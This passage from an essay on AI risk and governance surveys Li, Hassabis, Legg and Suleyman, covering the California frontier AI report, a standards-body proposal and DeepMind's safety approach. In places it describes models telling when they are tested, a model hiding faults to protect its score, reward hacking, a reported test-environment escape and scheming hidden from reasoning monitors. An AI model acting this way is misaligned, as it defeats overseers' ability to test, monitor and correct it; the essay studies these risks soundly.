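She went further in an August 2026 interview with Bloomberg. According to NetEase's Chinese account of the interview, she criticized Silicon Valley's stories about human extinction and AGI ruling over people because they distract from real policy work. She also thought it dangerous for anyone to believe they know better than everyone else what is best for humanity, though she didn't name any company.

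Li took some of the blame for the public's fear. "We've done a bad job communicating with the public," she said in the same interview, according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI*. She wanted the US to show a positive path, though she also had a commercial reason to want one, since her company had raised $1 billion that February. A few days earlier, Amodei had denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he blamed a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. Both could be partly right, since people who already distrust an industry may well distrust it more when its leaders talk about extinction.

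### The California report

The California report shows that Li's wish for policy based on science doesn't mean ignoring dangers that haven't happened yet.

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Li had opposed the bill in Fortune, arguing that it would hurt open-source developers and universities while doing nothing about bias and deepfakes. Newsom then asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, for advice on governing AI. The office of the Governor of California (2025) described their task as an "empirical, science-based" analysis of the most capable models and their risks.

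*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published in June 2025. Other people were the lead writers, so the wording may not be Li's, but she was one of three co-leads and put her name to it.

Besides harms that have already been observed, the authors accept evidence from theory, simulations, tests in which people try to make a system fail, and the history of other technologies. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

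One of their historical cases is the internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines connected to the internet. It spread to between 5 and 10% of them within a day, and Morris couldn't stop it. Researchers had known about such weaknesses for years, but by the time the internet became a commercial network it was too late to secure its foundations. The authors concluded that safety has to go into early designs, and that oversight should cover risks "that have not yet been observed in the world".

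Their other main cases are about secrecy. Tobacco companies had their own research showing that smoking was harmful, and oil companies had models that predicted global warming quite accurately. Both industries told the public that the science was uncertain. The authors were careful not to accuse AI companies of the same thing, but they didn't want governments to rely on a company's word. Their phrase for this was "trust but verify", and they recommended:

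- public information about how companies get their data, keep their models secure, test them before release and track their effects afterward
- legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models
- a system for reporting harmful incidents after release
- thresholds for deciding which companies the rules cover, based on measures such as computing power or number of users, which officials can change as the technology changes

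The authors endorsed no particular bill, but Bommasani and Singer's recommendations informed the final version of SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, which passed later that year. These measures are milder than what people who fear extinction usually want. None would by itself stop a company from training a dangerous model, but they would make outsiders more likely to find out.

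The authors were uncertain whether the people warning of the most extreme risks were right, but wrote that if they were, the cost of doing nothing now would be "extremely high". They also noted that evidence about loss of control had grown in the three months since their draft. For example, models could often tell when someone was testing them, so tests might make them look safer than they are. The report took such worries seriously rather than dismissing them as science fiction. Oddly, given Li's other concerns, it leaves out AI's effect on jobs.

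### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Li and Ng both say that talk of extinction takes attention away from more useful work. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only flattering results.

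Participants were divided into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

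The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the group that read nothing.

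| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | Study 1: +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Study 2: −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Study 2: +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |

The P values are corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested, and by convention a result is significant if its P value is below 0.05. Only the fall of 0.42 fits the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed significance and disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with more people. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

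This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as an example of a wider pattern, in which people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others. The rise of 0.18 in the first study fits that pattern, but the result was weaker when the study was repeated, so it isn't well established.

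However, Li's complaint in August 2026 was about policy work, and Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions. People can rate two dangers as serious on a questionnaire without choosing between them, but a legislature that spends an afternoon on one can't spend the same afternoon on the other. Five headlines are also very little exposure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 millions of people suddenly learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. An experiment from 2024 can't show what effect weeks of such news would have. A better test of Li's claim would track what lawmakers and funders spend their time and money on.

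Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer some support for her emphasis. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to get people involved in AI policy for long, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This shows that present harms are a better way to get people's attention, but not that they are the bigger danger.

### Harms without precedent

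The main objection to Li's priorities is that today's harms may be a poor guide to the worst future harms. Records of past harm can't include human extinction, because no one would survive to keep them. A company could also remove all bias from a hiring program without learning anything about how to control a system smarter than its developers.

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) makes a related argument against the editors of Nature, who had asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. It argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths, while Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million means 800. The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, which is partly why Li would rather start with harms that people can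 study.

A good reply from her side is that the same institutions can deal with both. A whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a biased lending model and one who reports a model that deceives its testers. Incident reports and independent tests would also supply some of the missing evidence about extreme risks. Governments can set these up without first settling the argument about extinction.

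The reply is weaker if we can't recover from the first serious failure. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee that broadly shared Li's priorities. The committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and shouldn't distract policymakers. But it couldn't rule out a catastrophe, and it noted that one would have no early-warning indicators.

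The nuclear example doesn't fully solve this either. Physicists could predict what an atomic bomb would do because they had a theory of how it worked. Li said in 2025 that AI's capabilities had "100% outrun theory", and that the models contained a great deal researchers didn't understand. If so, researchers can't yet estimate how likely the extreme risks are, which makes those risks as hard to dismiss as to confirm.

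## Demis Hassabis: build AGI carefully and under shared rules

Hassabis agrees with Li that researchers don't understand AI well enough to say how likely the worst outcomes are. He sees this as a reason to test the most capable models before release and, if necessary, to slow down. But he also badly wants AGI to exist and has worked toward it for more than 20 years. Until August 2026, he ran one of the few labs with a real chance of building it.

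### Why build it at all

Discussing AGI with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he had spent his career on AI because it should be "the ultimate tool for science". His best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Laboratories can spend years working out a single shape, and DeepMind has given away predictions for more than 200 million proteins. He hopes AGI will bring similar advances in drugs, clean energy and new materials. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of July 14, 2026, he guessed that AGI's effect could be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed.

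He divides the technical dangers into two groups. Bad actors could repurpose a useful system to do harm, and people could lose control of systems that act on their own and help improve themselves. In Davos he called this "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", and was sure that the best minds could solve it if they worked together. But the work is fragmented because companies are racing each other, and so are the United States and China. He wrote in July that progress was outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology.

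The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the problem is tractable. Hassabis supports it mainly with his faith in human ingenuity, and he doesn't estimate how long a solution would take. Russell's point about the asteroid applies here too, because a five-year slowdown won't be enough if reliable control takes 30 years to find.

AlphaFold gives Hassabis some grounds for optimism, since it predicted protein shapes after researchers had struggled with the problem for about 50 years. But DeepMind could check AlphaFold's predictions against shapes that laboratories had already measured. Nobody has a similar way to check whether a system smarter than its testers is safe. Hassabis made a related point in Davos when he said that AI would automate coding and mathematics sooner than natural science because people can check results in those fields more easily.

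### A risk without a number

Like Hinton and Bengio, Hassabis signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, but he still won't give a p(doom). In a July 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that a number would imply a precision nobody has. He said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible.

Calling the risk "non-zero" commits Hassabis to very little, since Ng's 1 in 10 million is also above zero. He disagrees with Ng in calling it "non-negligible". His refusal to be more precise is reasonable, because there are no past AGIs from which to calculate a rate, but it leaves his position vague. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% could both call it non-negligible, and they would probably accept very different delays.

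An audience member in Davos asked Hassabis about the Fermi paradox, which the questioner considered the strongest argument for doom. We see no other civilizations even though the galaxy is large and old, and one possible explanation is that their own technology destroyed them. Hassabis replied that in that case we should be able to see the AIs, or at least paper clips coming toward us, a joking reference to a thought experiment in which a badly instructed AI turns everything into paper clips. This is a good reply if an AI that destroyed its makers would go on to spread through the galaxy, but it doesn't work for an AI that destroyed them and then stopped, or for a virus that someone designed with AI's help.

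### The promises Google made

Hassabis has been trying to put AGI under some kind of outside control since at least 2014. When Google bought DeepMind that January, the founders asked Google to promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes or surveillance, and to set up a board to oversee the technology's ethics and safety. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a secret agreement would have given this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

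Google never published the names of the board's members. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and a few months later Musk helped found OpenAI. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such a powerful technology. According to The Wall Street Journal, Google ended those talks in 2021.

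The military promise didn't last either. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and companies and governments should work together on national security. The deal with the US military that led several employees to resign followed in April 2026. Even if the world has become more dangerous since 2014 and the change was right, the founders had wanted a promise that would hold when Google had a strong reason to break it, and they never had a way to enforce one.

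### Lessons from climate science and physics

Hassabis later proposed that governments set up international bodies for AI. In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, he told The Guardian that the world should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research and reports to governments. Next he wanted an AI safety research equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries fund together. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might eventually audit AI projects.

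By February 2025 Hassabis was calling for a CERN for AGI itself. This was a much bigger request than a joint laboratory for safety research, which could work alongside competing companies. Sharing the last steps to AGI would have to replace at least part of the competition.

The climate panel idea has made the most progress. Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety, whose first full edition came out in January 2025, and that August the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. These groups can inform governments about the evidence, but they can't compel companies to do anything. The CERN idea has made no progress. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, told the two men that it was "a million years from where we are" when she chaired their discussion at Davos.

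### The 2026 plan, step by step

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a more modest plan that the United States could start alone. The timing helped, because in June the US government had used export controls against Anthropic's most capable models, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

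Hassabis wanted a Standards Body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and gives it its authority.

The body would first decide which models to cover. It would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, set thresholds on them, and update the tests as models improved. Any model that reached the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". This avoids relying on computing power, a measure that Ng objects to and that becomes less reliable as training gets more efficient. A developer could try to escape review by keeping a model's scores down, but Hassabis thinks most would want the label because it would bring prestige.

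Frontier Labs would then share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum. That is a short time to find a flaw that appears only after a model has worked unsupervised for weeks.

At first the labs would take part voluntarily. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the US market. Hassabis wrote that this requirement could follow quickly, but he gave no date and didn't say who would judge whether the tests were good enough. Labs would also have to work with the body on serious flaws found after release.

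The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas. In models that act on their own, testers could look for deception and attempts to get around safety measures. They would also check that labs followed good practices, such as having models write out their reasoning in words people can read. The labs would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security was involved.

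Industry would pay most of the cost, since skilled testers and large-scale computing are expensive. Hassabis told Axios that independent experts, such as winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, should hold a majority on the board. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. The rules would apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed.

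Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that this avoids the charge of regulatory capture. The exemption does answer the complaint that safety rules would overload small companies with paperwork. But a small company or open-source project that caught up with Google would face the full process just as it became a serious competitor.

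Finally, if the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs. This is the most ambitious power in the plan, but Hassabis described it in only part of a sentence and didn't say what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it or what would happen to a lab that refused.

The plan also has a gap, because the compulsory test would come before release, but a lab can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. This matters given his own fears, since if AI systems start improving their successors, they will do so inside the labs. Kahn's newsletter also reported that an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment while the company was still testing it internally.

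### Support and criticism

The plan drew support from people who seldom agree. Suleyman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, according to Kahn. Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of the models. Amodei wanted a stronger plan, in which a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation could block unsafe models.

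Many of the critics objected to FINRA itself. Kahn noted that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labeled no firms, although SLCG, a consulting firm, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. This record counts against using FINRA as a model, though it doesn't prove that an AI version would be equally weak.

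The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the funding plan to how credit-rating agencies were funded in 2008, when they took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. It was written by three people, two of them former government AI officials, and argues that only money from outside the industry should pay for defining what "safe" means, though AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be state secrets.

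They also worry about measurement. Researchers have no settled way to assess a frontier model, and a certificate may no longer hold if the developer changes the model a month later. Any regulator would face this problem, but it is worse for Hassabis because his plan ends the voluntary stage only when the tests have been shown to work. If nobody can agree that they do, the voluntary stage could go on indefinitely. Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepted the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary stage but showed no enthusiasm for it. He wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, along with independent audits.

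Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, had the opposite worry about who would be in charge. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, he argued that since a Supreme Court decision in June, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, so an AI regulator under the SEC would also answer to the White House. He preferred independent standards and auditors, and pointed to international accounting rules as an example. The accounting profession set up the original standards committee in 1973, and it became independent only in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it did.

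That history is encouraging for Hassabis, since it shows that an industry club can grow into a respected institution. But that growth took 28 years and pressure from a regulator, and Hassabis expects AGI in a few years.

Even a strict American body would have limited reach abroad. A foreign company that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests, and other countries might accept the results, as many do with US decisions on medicines. But as Kahn pointed out, a government that built a powerful model for its own army wouldn't need the body's permission, because it wouldn't be selling the model.

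### What happened next

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write a similar plan for a regulator under the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), as the story was titled in Claims Journal, added that the president hadn't yet seen the plan. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

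The companies went ahead without the government. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and still used FINRA as the model (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

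This keeps the industry part of Hassabis's plan but drops the federal part. FINRA can discipline brokers because it has the SEC's backing. A private AI body could test models and embarrass a lab that ignored the results, but it couldn't keep a model off the market, and companies that hadn't joined would have no duty to cooperate. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argued that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Hassabis would presumably agree, since he had asked for federal oversight.

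Hassabis was still urging caution in September. When Amodei called that month for the industry to slow its advance, Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

On October 14, Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents were "early warning shots". According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), he said that today's systems aren't powerful enough to do major damage, but that the same weaknesses will matter more as systems improve, and bigger incidents could come within a year or two. He wanted AI companies to borrow safety practices from biology and nuclear power, and to certify models through a process that was proportionate to the risk and could change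 quickly. But InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026) noted that he hadn't signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists asked for similar restrictions.

The warning is close to Ng's argument about aviation, in which engineers learn from early crashes, but Hassabis thinks the period of small crashes may be short.

### Racing while regretting the race

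In January 2023 Hassabis told Time magazine that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things. Three months later, with ChatGPT getting far more public attention, Google merged its two AI labs under him to catch up. In Davos he credited the recovery that followed to bringing back "intensity and focus" and a startup mentality, and said his lab was getting used to shipping models faster and faster. Later in the same conversation he said it might be good for the world to go a bit slower. He also warned that self-improving AI, which he said "we're all working on", carries risks.

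Another, more specific criticism of Hassabis concerns Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The company took about three weeks to publish the model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international pledge on AI safety. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Hassabis's Standards Body would encourage developers to publish model cards, among other practices.

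He replies that he didn't choose this race and can't end it alone. He told The Guardian in August 2025 that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer and produced more things like AlphaFold first. In Davos he said that a slower pace would require coordination. Minton Beddoes ended the session by telling both men that they could do something about it, and there was no time for them to answer. The July plan is the closest thing to an answer, because if a body slowed all the leading labs together, none of them would have to slow down before the others.

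This is a fair defense of continuing, since Google's rivals would probably carry on if it quit, and Hassabis would have less influence over them. It is a much weaker defense of the late model card, which Google could have published on time with very little effort and without anyone else's agreement.

It also leaves out DeepMind's part in starting the race. Hassabis and his co-founders set out to build AGI in 2010, when few serious researchers would use the term, and hoped a careful lab could build it first. Musk helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with what DeepMind might build.

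## Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman: two other views from DeepMind's founders

Hassabis's two co-founders worry about different things. Legg worries about what a very capable system would try to do, a concern that goes back to an equation he published three years before DeepMind was founded. Suleyman worries more about who gets hold of AI, whether governments can cope once it is widespread and, more recently, whether people will start to treat it as a person.

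### Intelligence as an equation

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would work equally well for a person, a fly or a machine. They collected definitions from psychologists and other experts and boiled them down to a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

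- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. After each action it returns an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
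- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights greatly affect the scores. Suppose one game gives a reward whenever the player presses a different button from last time, and its shortest program is 5 bits long, while the shortest for chess is 30 bits (the real numbers would be much larger). A simple learner that earns half the available reward in the button game gets 0.5 × 1/32, or about 0.016, for that game alone. A perfect chess program that can do nothing else gets about one billionth. This is why Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic learning program.

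Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by running agents on a large sample of randomly generated programs. Legg and Hutter justified the weights in Υ by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this justification.

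More important for the debate about risk, the equation leaves out whether an agent's goals are good. It treats intelligence as skill at reaching goals, measured by how much reward the agent collects. The reward comes with the environment and can be for anything, so an agent gets the same credit for earning a point by curing a patient as for earning it by poisoning one.

Suppose a hospital rewards an AI system for shortening its waiting list. A weak system might find some unused appointments, while a stronger one might find that deleting patients from the list is quicker. The stronger system gets more reward but leaves the hospital further from what it wanted. The boat-racing program that went in circles had the same fault on a small scale. The equation leaves out whether the reward matches what people want. The alignment problem is to make sure that it does, and this becomes more important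 as Υ increases.

Legg and Hutter noticed a related difficulty. A perfect agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compared to a person taking drugs. They thought a more accurate model would put the goals in a separate system, but they didn't need that accuracy for a definition.

None of this shows that a very intelligent machine will have bad goals. It shows that intelligence alone won't give it good ones.

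### Early warnings

In his 2008 thesis, Legg argued that machines much smarter than people were physically possible. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts. The wires on a microchip were about 20 times thinner than the fibers that connect brain cells, and they carried signals 4 million times faster. Legg didn't claim to know when anyone would build such a machine, but he thought even a small chance of one in the foreseeable future was reason enough to start thinking seriously about the consequences. The topic was almost taboo among researchers at the time.

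He also warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. This follows from his definition, since a machine with a very high score could achieve a vast range of goals. He thought people might avoid a disaster and enjoy great prosperity if they prepared carefully.

In 2011, a year after he helped found DeepMind, Legg answered emailed questions for the forum LessWrong. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered pathogen close behind. He said the chance of badly done AI leading to human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

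Legg gave these figures on the assumption that someone had already done AI badly. A p(doom) would also have to include the chance of that happening, which he didn't give. Even if that chance were only 1 in 100, the low end of his range would come to 1 in 2,000 overall, which is 5,000 times Ng's estimate. His range is so wide that it isn't much more precise than Hassabis's "non-zero", but even its low end isn't negligible.

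Legg also feared in that interview that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might be secretly panicking and getting into an arms race, a prediction that looks accurate now. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem too, because it is hard to make AGI safe without knowing how it will work. Ng raised much the same objection four years later and concluded that safety work could wait. Legg wanted far more money for it, though he thought money alone wouldn't help much and might even make things worse.

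### Reasoning about ethics

Legg signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk (The Cognitive Revolution, *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*). By then language models had given him something more concrete to work with. In *System Two Safety*, a talk that December, Legg (2023) suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI might be "to do the obvious thing".

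The title refers to psychologists' distinction between quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Legg set a modest target: an AGI should be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person, who wouldn't try to turn the world into paper clips. He argued that any such system needs a good understanding of the world, including people and their values, as well as reliable reasoning and a clear specification of the ethics it should follow.

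With those in place, developers would build a loop around the model so that, before acting, it considers possible actions, predicts their consequences and chooses the one that best fits the specified ethics. In the hospital example, the model would foresee that patients deleted from the waiting list would go untreated, so it would reject that plan. Legg thought models could plausibly have the knowledge and reasoning within a few years. He didn't expect ordinary human ethics to be very hard to specify, because a model that understands people would already have learned them.

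Legg had made a similar proposal that October. The forum post *Shane Legg interview on alignment* welcomed it as more concrete than anything from OpenAI or Anthropic, but a commenter objected that understanding the world better and being able to reflect would make a system more capable without aligning it.

This is the main objection to Legg, and it is a strong one. A good con artist understands other people's values very well. Legg gives good reasons to think his three properties are necessary, but he assumes that a loop would make them sufficient. Ng's claim that models are safe because they know what people want has the same gap.

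Legg's best reply is that people could read a system's reasoning. In the October interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he wanted people to check how a system reaches its decisions. A system would find it much harder to deceive people who could read all its plans. The DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that Legg helps direct, has published a similar argument by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who want developers to monitor models' written reasoning for scheming and deception and to try to keep that reasoning readable. The check fails if a model can do the important thinking without writing it down, or if it writes down reasons that aren't its real ones.

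### Four ways for AI to do serious harm

DeepMind doesn't rely on readable reasoning alone. Legg is one of many co-authors of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which divides severe risks into four areas. An electricity grid can illustrate all of them:

| Area | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses AI to do harm | A saboteur has a model attack the grid |
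| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly does something its developers didn't intend | A model that runs the grid hides a fault to protect its score |
| Mistakes | An AI system does harm without knowing it | The model overloads a line that it doesn't know is damaged |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations and AI systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | Competing suppliers' systems each cut costs until nobody has spare capacity |

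The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, it proposes testing models for dangerous abilities, restricting who can use those abilities, protecting the models from theft and monitoring what people do with them.

They propose two layers of defense against misalignment. Developers should try to train a model with the right aims, partly through "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. In case that fails, they should also monitor the model and limit its access, as a bank does with employees who handle money.

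The limits on access answer the con artist objection better than readable reasoning does, because they can still work when the model has bad aims. They are less reassuring for a system much smarter than whoever is watching it. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, said he expects to see most problems coming and can work on them now. He accepted that there is some extra risk when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over, since nobody can rehearse that safely.

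Legg once ranked AI as the century's biggest risk, but his response to the idea of slowing down has been cautious and mild. He told the Financial Times in September that AI's capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and that Amodei's call to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

### Containment

*The Coming Wave* (2023), which Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar, is mostly about containment, by which he means society's ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. Containment would remain a problem even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. The "wave" consists mainly of AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. He considers arguments about when superintelligence will arrive a distraction, because much less capable systems could already cause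 a crisis.

Suleyman argues from history that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and that rulers who resist them usually give in. The Ottoman Empire held out against printing in Arabic script for centuries, for example, before allowing it. He thinks AI will be even harder to hold back. It improves very quickly, it can increasingly act on its own, and the same system can help design a medicine or a weapon. Above all, it gives small groups the kind of power that used to require an army. Meanwhile, countries want an advantage over their rivals, companies want profits, and scientists want to publish.

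This is why Suleyman stresses misuse and proliferation. A well-behaved model in one laboratory doesn't help much if a terrorist has a copy of another. One of his main examples is the WannaCry attack of 2017, which used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed for its own use and then lost control of. The attack locked computers around the world, and British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments.

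Suleyman thinks the wave will also weaken the governments we normally expect to deal with threats like this. Cyberattacks, disinformation and lost jobs would leave states with less money and public trust just when they need both. A frightened government might then watch everyone all the time, which he also considers a disaster. But he doesn't want to stop developing new technology, because he thinks aging societies need it to maintain their standard of living. So he looks for a narrow path between catastrophe and a surveillance state.

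His ten steps toward it include much more safety research, outside audits (he later backed Hassabis's standards body), international treaties, and controls on choke points, such as the few companies that can make the most advanced chips. He presents these controls mainly as a way to gain time. He also wants critics of the technology to help build it, as he has done.

Much of this plan needs strong governments that cooperate with each other, but Suleyman explains in the rest of the book why we shouldn't count on having them. He can reply that partial containment has worked before. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an international treaty phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

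This is a fair reply, but a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, whereas anyone with enough storage can copy a published AI model. Containing the chips that train AI is much more plausible than containing a model that is already on thousands of computers.

### AI that seems conscious

In August 2025 Suleyman warned of another danger, which comes from how people respond to AI. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) argued that developers will soon be able to build systems that convincingly appear conscious. They could do it by combining abilities that mostly exist already, such as fluent language, a long memory, a warm personality and claims about the system's own experiences. In a newspaper column, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), he called the debate over whether AI can really be conscious a distraction and wrote that the illusion is what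 matters in the near term.

Suleyman's central worry, in a passage Willison quotes, is that many people will believe so strongly in the illusion that AI is conscious that they campaign for AI rights, "model welfare" and even citizenship. This would also make containment harder, because switching off a citizen would be something like killing, not just a technical decision. He therefore wants AI that always presents itself as AI and doesn't claim to suffer, feel jealous or want a life of its own.

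Legg and Hutter had also set consciousness aside, but for a different reason, which was that it mattered to their definition of intelligence only if it affected how well a machine performed. Suleyman thinks the appearance of consciousness could change how people behave even if it has no effect on the machine.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of one of Suleyman's later essays, a commenter feared that Suleyman would end up denying that there are any valid ethical concerns about how people treat digital minds. If he is wrong about the machines and an AI system really could suffer, training it never to say so would hide the evidence without stopping the suffering.

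Suleyman can reasonably reply that a chatbot's claims about its feelings were never good evidence, because it learned to talk from people who have feelings. He can add that if developers left out the wish for independence, and not just the words for it, they would have less reason to worry, whether the system was a convincing illusion or a real mind. This reply doesn't cover a system that still has the wish but has learned to deny it.

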